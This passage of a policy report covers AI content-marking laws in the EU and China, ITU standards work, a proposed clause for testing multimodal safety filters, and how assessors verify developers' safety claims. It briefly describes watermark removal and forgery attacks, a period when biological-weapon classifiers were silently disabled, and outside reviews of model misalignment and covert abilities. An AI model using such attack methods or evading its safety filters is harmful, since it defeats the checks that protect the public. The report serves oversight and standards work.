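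The work above concerns marks and records, but the ITU has also proposed a method for evaluating deepfake detectors. In April 2026 its security group agreed to start work on the method, subject to confirmation in June (ITU, 2026). The work item's title refers to the security evaluation of a "detection model component". A good score for that component would not necessarily apply to a whole moderation system, which also has to extract frames and decide what to do with the result.

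### What the EU and China require

China was the first to make marking compulsory. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other government bodies issued labelling rules in March 2025, alongside a mandatory national standard, GB 45438. Both took effect on 1 September 2025.

In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act has required new generative systems to mark their output since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

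| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden marks | Required for audio, images, video and text | Required in metadata; watermarks encouraged |
| Visible or audible labels | Organisations must label deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest | Services must label content that could confuse or mislead the public |
| Form of the label | Clear at first exposure; official icons are optional | Fixed details, such as text at least 5% as high as an image's shorter side |
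| Social media platforms | Generally outside Article 50 if they only host content | Must check for marks and warn viewers |

Under the Chinese rules, a platform labels a post as generated if it finds the hidden metadata, as possibly generated if the only evidence is the user's declaration, and as suspected if it detects other traces of generation. A user can ask an AI service for a copy without a visible label, but the service has to explain the user's responsibilities and keep records for at least six months.

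The EU's law leaves the methods open. The details are in a voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, which the Commission and the member states' AI Board judged adequate in July. Gleiss Lutz's *New EU Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains that no single technique meets the law's four criteria, which are effectiveness, interoperability, robustness and reliability. The code therefore generally requires two layers:

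- an imperceptible watermark in all generated content
- signed and time-stamped metadata in every format that can carry it.

Plain text needs only the watermark, and output databases are optional. For texts under 200 tokens, the law firm Gleiss Lutz describes a looser reliability requirement, while Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) says such texts need no watermark.

The code doesn't name a metadata format, but IPTC says only C2PA fits its description. Developers who sign also have to provide a detection tool, usually free, and preserve existing metadata when someone edits a marked picture with their system. By 2 February 2027 they must make their watermark detectors work together. They could, for example, share one detector or give each file a public signpost to the right one. Google has already taken a step in that direction. It released its SynthID detector for images and videos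 worldwide in October and plans to support Apple's models (Romero, 2026, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*).

By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the section for developers, according to the European Commission. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Neither xAI nor Midjourney, which makes a popular image generator, was on the list. If people in the EU use their output, the law still applies to them, and they have to show regulators that their own methods are adequate.

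Some of the supporting rules were late. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) says that the Commission approved the content of guidelines on Article 50 in July, but that they would apply only after formal adoption in every official language. 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) reported that the EU was still writing common technical standards for marks when the December deadline arrived.

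### Arguments over marking

In 2023 the UK government accepted the usual objection that people with bad intentions will remove the marks, but argued that marks are still useful because they make misuse harder and more expensive. That seems right for most fakes, whose makers use a popular service and don't bother to remove the marks, but marks are a weak defence against a well-funded influence campaign.

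The EU's demand for free detectors makes watermarks somewhat easier to remove. An attacker can alter a picture, check it, and repeat until the detector no longer finds the watermark. The UK government had suggested that developers might need to restrict information about their watermarks for this reason. A developer can limit how many checks an anonymous user makes, but journalists and researchers need more checks, and the code guarantees them free access.

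Forging a watermark may do more harm than removing one. *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Müller et al., 2025) shows that an attacker needs only one marked image to copy certain watermarks onto real photographs. A politician could use such a forgery to dismiss a genuine picture as AI-generated. Signed metadata is much harder to forge without the signer's private key, so a detector should report which mark it found along with its verdict.

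Developers of open-weight models have less control. If a separate program adds the watermark, anyone running the model can delete that program. Fernandez and colleagues prevented this by training the watermark into the image decoder, but further training can remove it. WITNESS (2026) asked the EU to strengthen the code's requirements for open-weight models. According to Freshfields, the final version instead softened the requirements for model-level marking. A company that offers an open model as a service still has to mark the output, but a person running it at home for private use probably won't.

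As marks become common, people may also trust unmarked pictures more than they should. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook et al., 2020) found a similar effect with news. When some false headlines carried warnings, participants rated false headlines without warnings as more accurate. The effect disappeared when some true headlines also carried a "verified" label, because a missing label no longer implied that someone had checked the story. This is a good argument for signing genuine photographs as well as generated ones, and for detectors that report "no mark found" and never "real".

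Ball (2026) makes the more basic complaint in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that someone who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from a mark only machines can read. The problem grew in August, when Google let users remove the visible marks on generated content but kept the hidden ones (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*). China's approach handles this better because it requires platforms to read the marks and tell viewers. But its "suspected" label relies on the weakest kind of evidence, so some real photographs will also be labeled as suspected.

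Metadata also raises privacy concerns. Someone who uses AI to blur witnesses' faces in a protest video may not want the file to record where and when they edited it. WITNESS argued that developers would disagree about what counts as personal data in signed metadata. The final code encourages developers to leave sensitive information out of the richer, optional metadata. A standard could make that the default and require the user's consent before the metadata includes anything that identifies them.

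### What a conformity test could measure

An assessor can check metadata with pass-or-fail tests. The assessor generates a file, verifies the signature, changes one pixel and confirms that the metadata reader reports the change. For an image editor, the assessor uploads a photograph with Content Credentials and checks that the edited version still includes the earlier record.

Watermarks need measured error rates, but *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) points out that there are no widely accepted benchmarks yet. Developers will at first rely on their own tests. A common test could use the criteria in a draft of the code, which ISMS.online describes in *What's in the New EU AI Act Code of Practice*. They cover accuracy under controlled conditions, how accuracy varies with the length and type of content, and robustness to operations such as mirroring, cropping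 and compression.

A standard would have to add numerical requirements, starting with the false-alarm rate, because a detector can find more marks by flagging more files. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the company would have to run about 30,000 unmarked files through the detector with no false alarms. The assessor would then measure how many marked files the detector still finds after each operation and after realistic sequences of them, including a photograph of a screen or a recording from a loudspeaker. Results should be reported separately for images, speech, music, video and text, and the video tests should check the pictures and soundtrack individually.

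Deliberate removal needs its own test. The test should limit how much an attack may degrade the content, since anyone can destroy a watermark by ruining the picture. The results should include how long the attackers worked and what share of the marks they removed. The test attackers should have access to the company's public detector, because real attackers will.

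## Turning a practice into a standard

A company can adopt its own watermark or filter test within weeks. Its competitors have to use the same test only after a standards body agrees on the wording and a law, contract or customer then requires it. Agreement can take years, while developers replace their leading models every few months.

### From a proposal to a published text

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has already published a standard for evaluating multimodal models and is drafting another on their security. Its standards, which it calls Recommendations, go through five steps:

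1. **Proposal.** A government, company or other member submits a paper. A study group, the committee for that field, decides whether to open a work item and names editors.
2. **Drafting.** Members send in text, and the editors combine it into a baseline that the group keeps revising.
3. **Consensus.** When the group considers the draft mature, a meeting "consents" to it. Members don't all have to like the text, but none should still be pressing a serious objection.
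4. **Approval.** Members have four weeks to comment. ITU's *About AAP* explains that experts then resolve the comments and may open a further review, normally of three weeks.
5. **Revision.** Members propose amendments or a new edition.

This is the faster of two approval routes. ITU uses the slower one for texts that may affect regulation, consulting governments after a draft is ready and deciding at a later meeting.

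Starting a standard is easy, but finishing one is less certain. In June 2026, ITU's security group accepted 71 of 78 proposed work items, according to ITU's *Executive Summary* (2026). At the same meeting, the group declined to approve a set of guidelines on digital watermarking.

The history of F.748.77, a general framework for assessing foundation models (models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks), shows which stages of making a standard take the most time. The dates come from ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025), the standard's ITU approval record and CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models*.

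| Step | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Work item registered | 22 August 2023 | |
| Consent | 17 October 2025 | 787 |
| Approval | 14 December 2025 | 58 |
| Publication | 11 March 2026 | 87 |

ITU has already made approval much faster. Until 1988 it approved standards only at the end of each four-year study period, and the procedure it adopted in 2000 cut the time from consent to approval to as little as ten weeks, as Lightwave's *ITU-T accelerates standards process* describes. F.748.77 went from consent to approval in just over eight weeks. The whole process took more than thirty months, most of which members spent agreeing on the text, so even instant approval would have saved only two months.

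Approval can also be slow after a standard's text is finished. ITU posted a draft of F.748.74, its standard for evaluating multimodal models, on 16 October 2025. The meeting that consented to it on 1 May 2026, six and a half months later, used the same version (ITU, 2026). OpenAI took less time than that to go from outside tests of an unfinished GPT-5.5 to clearing Astra for release.

Revision can be slow too. A draft of ITU's approval rules suggests waiting at least two years before most amendments, unless the change only adds to what members agreed or corrects a significant error or omission.

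ITU can move faster on documents that set no requirements, such as technical reports. In November 2025, two Chinese organisations proposed a technical report on security benchmarks for foundation models (ITU, *Proposal on draft new work item Technical Report XSTR.AI-GSB*, 2025). ITU's security group agreed the finished report less than seven months later.

### Who writes the standards

The meeting that consented to F.748.74 had 55 participants from nine countries, 41 of whom attended remotely. It also opened 13 new work items. Each had at least one editor from a Chinese organisation, and for 11 of them all the editors were from Chinese organisations. The editors came mostly from telecoms companies, the state electricity grid, universities and research institutes, and none worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

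The security group is larger, with 410 participants from 54 countries in June 2026, but South Korea and China supplied about two-thirds of its 221 written contributions, and the United States supplied one contribution.

These figures don't mean the standards are bad. Members can only discuss the texts that someone submits, and Chinese and Korean organisations are submitting them. But most of the companies that test frontier models for dangerous abilities have put their experience into their own frameworks, as well as into the Frontier Model Forum and the EU code of practice. If they want ITU's standards to reflect that experience, they will have to send people to write them.

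### What the ITU standards measure

F.748.77 describes how to organise an assessment. The assessor works out what needs testing, prepares the equipment and data, runs the tests, analyses the results and may publish them. The assessment covers functionality, accuracy, reliability, security, interactivity and applicability. The standard also specifies that tools should give consistent results and not favour particular models, according to CADE.

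Security in this list includes how a model handles hostile inputs, so the framework allows for a safety test. But the framework is general, so two laboratories could follow the same workflow, choose different harmful requests and reach opposite conclusions. A companion standard on benchmarks, F.748.44, is more specific about abilities. Its ITU table of contents includes understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness, but has no heading for safety.

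F.748.74 came into force in June 2026, according to ITU's *Requirements and framework for evaluation of multimodal foundation models* (2026). It covers how well a model perceives, understands and generates different kinds of media. The public description in ITU's *Foundation Models Evaluation & Assessment* gives two examples of F.748.74's measures, word error rate and BLEU. Both compare a model's words with a reference text that the tester regards as correct.

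Word error rate measures transcription. The tester counts the words the model replaced, left out or added, and divides the total by the number of words in the reference:

word error rate = (replaced + left out + added) ÷ words in the reference.

Suppose a speaker says "do not mix bleach with ammonia". If the model writes "do not mix bleach and ammonia", it has replaced one of the six words. If it writes "do mix bleach with ammonia", it has left one out. Both transcripts have an error rate of about 17%, but the second could get someone killed.

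BLEU was designed for translation, and researchers also use it for image captions. It measures what share of the model's single words, pairs, triples and four-word sequences also appear in the reference. With those shares written as *p*₁ to *p*₄, the score is

BLEU = *B* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4).

*B* is a penalty for short answers. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − *r*/*c*), where *r* is the length of the reference and *c* the length of the output.

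If the reference is "do not heat the sealed flask", a model that writes "heat the sealed flask" reverses the warning but still scores 61 out of 100. Every word sequence in its output appears in the reference, so all four shares are 1, and the only deduction is the penalty for writing four words instead of six, which is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. A model that writes "never warm a closed container" gives the right warning but scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference. Testers normally calculate BLEU over many sentences, which evens out some of these distortions, but the score still measures shared wording and not whether an answer is safe.

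Neither measure can detect misuse. A model that perfectly transcribes a spoken request for a weapon has a word error rate of 0%, whether it then refuses or complies. If the reference is a translated bomb recipe, BLEU gives a faithful translation a score close to 100 and a refusal a score close to 0.

Word error rate is indirectly useful for safety because a filter that reads transcripts depends on their accuracy. Technical terms are often the hardest to transcribe, so a safety standard could calculate the error rate only for the terms on a filter's keyword list.

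### The draft nobody outside can read

ITU's other multimodal project deals more directly with safety. X.sgMMFM, "Security Guidelines for Multimodal Foundation Models", became a provisional work item on 2 April 2026, and the security group confirmed it in June. China Unicom, a telecoms company, submitted a revised draft for a September meeting, according to ITU's *1st Revised baseline text for X.sgMMFM* (2026). Only people with an ITU account that gives access to working documents can open that text.

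Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the draft requires tests of each combination of inputs, sets any pass mark or covers generated media. The title doesn't make clear whether "security" means protecting the model from attackers, protecting people from the model, or both. A developer that isn't a member can't prepare for the requirements or point out a mistake in them until late in the process.

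The draft is on the slower approval route. The group's next full meeting is in January 2027, and its recent meetings have been six to eight months apart. Even if the text were ready in January, governments would probably not approve it before the second half of 2027.

### What other bodies cover

Other standards bodies have written a good deal about AI, but very little about how to test a model's response to pictures, sound or video.

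ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is the best-known AI standard. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which a company runs its AI work. Auditors can certify a company against it whatever media its models use, so a company could earn the certificate without testing its model on harmful images. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023), on managing AI risks, also applies to any modality, but it offers guidance instead of requirements.

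In Europe, CEN and CENELEC are writing the standards meant to support the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Those standards matter legally, but they are not mainly about general-purpose models. ETSI, the third European standards body, published baseline security requirements for AI models and systems in TS 104 223 (2025). The requirements apply to any modality but do not set a separate test for each. ETSI's earlier report on deepfakes, GR SAI 011 (2023), discusses images, audio and video, but it only describes threats and countermeasures, without setting requirements.

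NIST, the American standards agency, covers more media. Its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) suggests actions to reduce the risks of generated text, images, audio and video, and *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) reviews ways to mark and detect such content. Both are voluntary and set no pass marks.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, scores models on safety. The first full version of its AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024, gives models typed prompts in 12 hazard categories and grades their written answers. A draft jailbreak benchmark followed in October 2025 and added requests that combine text with an image, but neither benchmark tests speech or video.

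A company that adds photographs to a text assistant can therefore use at least a draft benchmark, but one that adds live video and speech has to design most of its own safety tests. The authenticity standards for marking media are more developed, but they apply to content after a model has made it.

### The route through law

Lawmakers can also turn a practice into a rule without waiting for a standards committee. The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice took about nine months to draft, according to a statement by its chairs reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reported that nearly 1,000 people took part in the wider process. The Commission appointed independent experts to write the code, so they could settle disagreements without everyone's consent.

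The Safety and Security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments, which apply only to developers of models that pose systemic risk under the AI Act. A signatory adopts a safety framework, identifies and analyses risks, decides whether they are acceptable, and puts safety and security measures in place. It reports all this to the EU's AI Office before release. It also assigns responsibility within the company, reports serious incidents and keeps records.

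The code lists the ability to process several modalities as a possible source of systemic risk, and it requires evaluations "in the modalities relevant to the systemic risk". The developer decides which ones are relevant, so a company that imagines an attacker typing questions could leave out video. Another passage limits that choice by requiring tests to match how the company expects people to use the model, so a company that plans to sell a video assistant would find it hard to justify a text-only test.

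The code also requires a developer to revise its report to the AI Office if it has reason to believe that a change has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. Such changes include new abilities, more tools and new ways of building the model into products. If the change was deliberate, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. This is close to requiring a reassessment for every new modality, except that the developer judges whether the change is material.

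Some other passages cover media harms less well:

- The code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: CBRN attacks, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Abuse images of children and intimate images made without consent appear only as examples to consider when looking for further risks.
- A developer doesn't have to protect a model's weights under the code if the model is less capable than one that anyone can download. The code doesn't specify how to compare a model that is worse at text but better at copying voices.

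The Commission could begin enforcing the underlying duties on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Signing the code is not conclusive evidence that a developer complies. CSET thinks the chapter may influence norms outside Europe by serving as a minimum standard of practice.

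California's law relies more on disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its fullest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a safety framework that describes how the company approaches incorporating national and international standards, but it doesn't require the company to adopt any particular standard. A new standard would still have some influence, because a company that ignores it has to publish an approach that makes sense without it.

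For each new or substantially modified frontier model, the developer must also publish a report that lists the model's output modalities. The law doesn't require a list of inputs, so a company would have to disclose that it had added speech output but not live video input, even though video input might do more to help someone make a weapon.

The hypothetical company's video assistant is just above the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk and far below the threshold in California's SB 53. It would need an external evaluation and a report to the AI Office under EU rules, but nothing under SB 53.

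Three proposals in Congress would each create a federal regulator able to block dangerous models, but none had become law by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*.

### Adapting general rules to health care

A general standard can't cover everything that matters in a particular field. For health, the World Health Organization published *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health: Guidance on large multi-modal models* (2024), which makes more than 40 recommendations to governments, developers and health services. The guidance covers uses such as diagnosis, advice to patients and medical training.

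In health care, a wrong answer to an ordinary question can be as dangerous as a harmful request. If a patient photographs a mole and describes it aloud, the main risks are that the model misses a cancer or that a doctor trusts its answer too readily. A misuse filter wouldn't reduce either risk, and it might block a nurse who asks about lethal doses of a drug.

The WHO recommended that governments require independent audits, after release, of models in large-scale use, with published results broken down by characteristics such as age, race and disability. This would be useful for multimodal models because they may be less accurate on photographs of dark skin than on photographs of light skin, or make errors on speech affected by a stroke.

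To turn the recommendation into a testable requirement, a health standard would have to specify the condition, the kind of camera and the number of patients in each group. It would also need a limit on missed diagnoses for every group, because a good average can hide a bad result for a small group. A general multimodal standard could supply the parts that don't depend on medicine, such as version records and triggers for retesting.

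### Rewriting one clause

Many voluntary documents contain some version of the instruction "apply content filters to inputs and outputs". The EU code lists filtering as an example of a safety measure. The instruction is almost useless as a requirement, because a company could claim to meet it by running a keyword filter on typed messages while ignoring video.

The version below would give an assessor something to check. Its numbers are illustrative.

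| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Scope | The developer tests every public product built on a covered model, for each severe harm in its safety framework. The tests cover every combination of inputs the product accepts and every kind of output it produces. |
| Test method | An outside tester writes new requests and keeps them secret. The tester sends 60 harmful requests in each combination of inputs, then 300 in each of six combinations, including the two with the worst first results. Some requests are open, some are disguised, and some spread the harm across inputs that look harmless alone. The tester also sends 300 harmless requests on similar subjects in each of the six. For each kind of output, the tester gives the output filter 300 harmful answers from a version of the model without refusals. |
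| Pass criterion | In every full test, the filter catches at least 252 of 300 harmful items. The input filter blocks no more than 21 of 300 harmless requests. An answer counts as caught only if the filter stops it before the user receives the harmful part. |
| Evidence | The developer keeps the results for each combination, the versions and hashes of the model and filters, the rate at which the filter samples video, and every missed item. Assessors can inspect the missed items securely. |
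| Retesting | The developer repeats the tests before it adds a modality or materially changes the model, an encoder, a filter or the sampling rate. It also retests after a confirmed attack gets through, and at least every six months. |

The test method records the filter's decision separately from the model's. Otherwise, a model that refused everything could hide a broken filter, and the developer would find out about the fault only when somebody got past the refusals.

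The pass marks allow for chance. If a filter catches 252 of 300 harmful requests, the developer can be 95% confident that its true detection rate is above 80%. False alarms also need a limit, because a filter could otherwise pass by blocking everything. If the filter blocks no more than 21 of 300 harmless requests, the developer can be 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate is below 10%.

The best guard that Jiang and colleagues tested caught 86% of harmful requests, so an 80% detection rate is harder to meet than it may look. If that guard caught 86% in every combination, it would pass any one of the full input tests about 86% of the time, but all six only about 40% of the time. To pass reliably, a filter would need a true rate of nearly 90%. Every guard in that study would fail a 99% requirement, and a standard that nobody can meet is likely to lead to exemptions.

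A filter that misses one request in five is still a poor defence against biological weapons on its own. The standard would need a second clause that requires testing the whole product, with its refusals and filters working together, and permits far fewer harmful answers to reach the user.

Suppose the tester applies the clause to the company's video assistant:

| Inputs | Harmful requests caught | Result |
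|---|---|---|
| Typed text | 279 of 300 | Pass |
| Photograph and typed text | 258 of 300 | Pass |
| Video and speech | 204 of 300 | Fail |

The records show that the filter checks one frame every two seconds, while the model receives one every second. The company makes the filter check every frame the model receives, and the tester writes 300 new requests because the company has seen some of the old ones. If the filter still fails, the company can release the assistant without live video. The company would have complied with the original instruction to apply content filters on the first day.

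The clause requires several thousand requests for each harm, and a developer that updates its model every week can't repeat them all each time. A standard could allow the 60-request test for small changes and require the full tests at fixed intervals. It would also have to define "materially", because otherwise developers would classify very few of their changes as material.

### Whether to standardise now

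The main argument for waiting is that tests quickly become outdated. Götting and colleagues published their virology test in 2025, and within about a year several models had beaten the experts on it. Most committees would have taken longer than that to agree on the first edition of a standard, so one that adopted the test as proof of safety would have needed replacing before it was finished. A bad standard can also cause harm by giving companies a formal reason to stop looking for risks, especially where meeting it creates a legal presumption of compliance.

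The case for starting work on a standard now is that regulators and companies already have to decide how to evaluate models. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use standards, and the EU code requires "state-of-the-art" evaluations. Without a standard, each company chooses its own baseline and test, and outsiders can't compare the results. Waiting also lets whoever submits a draft first shape the standard, and the standards now in force are better suited to measuring transcription and translation than safety.

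Parts of the work are stable enough to standardise today. A standard could require developers to list every input, report results for each one, record the version tested and retest after adding a modality. Developers could have met these requirements in 2023 and will probably still be able to in 2030, because they don't depend on which benchmark is best in a given year.

The parts that change quickly could go in a separate technical report. The main standard would require an approved set of harmful requests, and the report would specify the current set and suggested pass marks. ITU agreed its report on security benchmarks in under seven months, compared with more than two years for F.748.77. However, a technical report has less authority and gets less scrutiny, so a small group could lower a pass mark without many people noticing. The main standard should therefore require the group to publish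 the reason for every change.

### Procedures or results

Standards writers also have to choose between telling developers what to do and telling them what to achieve. The EU code mostly prescribes procedures. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped key performance indicators, which are measurable targets, and advised readers not to expect them in the final version. The remaining numbers concern the process. For instance, Samwald and colleagues consider 20 business days suitable for most evaluations and require at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

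Procedural requirements can keep up with research without being amended. The code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, beyond accepted best practice, so the duty becomes stricter as methods improve. Procedures also work where no good measure exists. Nobody yet knows what test score would show that a model could help cause a pandemic, but an assessor can check that qualified people looked for that ability, had enough time and tested a version of the model that does not refuse requests.

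A company can follow every step of a procedure and still release a dangerous product. Procedures can also favour large companies, which have staff to write the documents. Two assessors may also disagree about whether a test was "appropriate", though they should agree on whether a filter caught 252 requests.

A standard that specifies results gives developers more freedom, because a company with a better kind of filter can use it without asking permission. But developers tend to improve whatever the standard measures. If the test used only English requests and still photographs, companies would have little reason to work on Korean speech. Keeping the test requests secret and changing the test regularly reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

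Whether a standard requires a numerical result or prescribes a procedure should depend on how well testers can measure the property. Standards for filters, watermarks and metadata can require numerical results, because a tester can present known examples and count the errors. Standards for dangerous abilities and manipulation need to prescribe procedures for now, with the scores reported but no single pass mark. A committee could replace a procedure with a required result once separate laboratories had tested the same model several times and reached the same verdict.

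## Checking whether developers do what they say

Assessors checking whether a developer has kept a promise or met a standard usually start with the developer's own documents. Even honest documents can omit what assessors most need to know, so a good assessment combines several kinds of evidence.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
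| System card, published with a new model | Which tests the developer reports, and on which version | Whether the developer ran other tests and left out the results |
| Risk report, covering a developer's models on a given date | Why the developer accepts the risk, and how its safeguards have changed | Whether the redacted parts support the argument |
| Incident report | That a particular failure happened, and how the developer responded | That there were no other failures |
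| Internal audit record | Whether the company's own auditors think its controls work | Whether managers influenced the auditors |
| Outside review | Whether an informed outsider accepts the developer's argument | Anything the reviewer didn't get to see |
| Raw test results | What the model did in those tests | What it does in situations nobody tested |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. For each threat, the report must describe what the company's models can do, how well its safeguards work, how much risk remains and why the benefits justify that risk. It must also disclose any noteworthy departure from the safeguards described in the previous report. The report must cover unreleased models if they pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier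 reports.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Listing the claims separately helps reviewers, who can reject one and work out how much of the conclusion depends on it. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was sceptical of these reports at first but now values them, presuming that Anthropic isn't silently leaving out the worst.

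The August report describes one serious failure. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. An internal setting had switched off both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms, and about 133 million exchanges took place on them. Anthropic later had a model search the messages, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from red teaming.

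In February 2026, while the classifiers were still off for contractors, Anthropic wrote that it had activated its stronger safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025. An assessor could have found this gap by sending a harmless marked request through every route to the model, including the contractors' platform. Comparing Anthropic's statement with its other documents would probably not have revealed the gap, and there were no monitoring records for this traffic. With a multimodal assistant, the assessor should send a marked request for each kind of input on each route.

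Incident reports have a similar weakness, because a company that doesn't look for failures will have few to report. xAI, for example, had no reliable way to count the harmful images people made with the Grok app. The assessor should ask how the company detects incidents before looking at how many it has recorded. A standard could require each record to include the model version, the inputs and outputs involved, when the problem began, and when and how someone noticed it. A long delay before anyone noticed would suggest that monitoring is weak, even if the incident was minor.

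Employees may know about failures that never appear in an incident report. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously, gives them a choice of recipients and updates its board quarterly. Its policy also rules out non-disparagement agreements that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

### Internal auditors and outside reviewers

An internal audit team checks a company's risk management and reports to the board, independently of senior managers. Schuett (2024) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI companies should have one. Board members who aren't executives work part-time and depend on managers for information, and the managers may tell them what they want to hear. When a chief risk officer tells the board that a model is safe enough to release, the head of internal audit can tell the board if the method behind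 that judgement is flawed.

Schuett cites studies from other industries that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. These associations may arise because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. He also concedes that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on individuals who can recognise a bad practice. An auditor who knows finance but not speech models could confirm that somebody signed the test report but miss that all the tests used typed text rather than speech.

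Outside reviewers are more independent, but the developer still decides what they see. Anthropic's arrangements with METR varied widely during 2026. For a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. METR also ran a few tests over 10 business days. The work was unpaid, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto the review but made no redactions.

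METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The extra access gave METR a better basis for its judgement, but the redactions meant readers could check less of it.

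These reviews have still exposed problems. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the February risk report. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

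METR has worked with other developers too. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in its previous engagements. All this work concerns misalignment, automated research and the companies' internal use of AI, so it is little help in judging a speech filter.

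### Grades from public evidence

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. It also sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew about, and the institute averaged their grades.

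| Company | Overall grade | Safety framework grade | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | No |

OpenAI's overall score was 2.28, which the institute gives as a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

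The reviewers criticised even the better frameworks. Few thresholds were numerical, OpenAI's leaders could override its safety advisory group, and it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had published no framework at all. Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had promised in Seoul to publish one by early 2025, so both had clearly breached a voluntary commitment. Outsiders can confirm this without special access.

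Most of the other grades are harder to interpret. The institute concedes that companies control what they disclose, that it had to assume their official reports were truthful, and that it often couldn't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It didn't grade the security of model weights because companies rarely disclose enough about it. The five companies that answered the survey had the five highest scores. They may well be the safest, but answering the survey gave the reviewers more evidence and was itself one of the indicators.

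Grades from different editions aren't strictly comparable either. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the winter edition, but the institute had since added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and a new reviewer had joined the panel. The experts could also weight the indicators within each area as they liked. Only one indicator, on watermarking, mainly concerns generated media. None separates safety tests by modality, so a company could add live video without testing it and keep the same grade.

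### How companies kept their promises to the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which Wang, Huang and colleagues presented at an AAAI/ACM conference in 2025, used narrower criteria. They examined the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators that kept the original wording. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

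Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on vaguely worded commitments, such as the promise to protect children. Companies trying to comply would have had the same difficulty interpreting them.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 24 and Google with 23. Apple scored lowest, with four. The average was a little over half. Results varied widely between commitments:

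| Commitment | Result |
|---|---|
| Red teaming | Only OpenAI and Anthropic documented tests covering all the listed risks |
| Information sharing | 53% on average; only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
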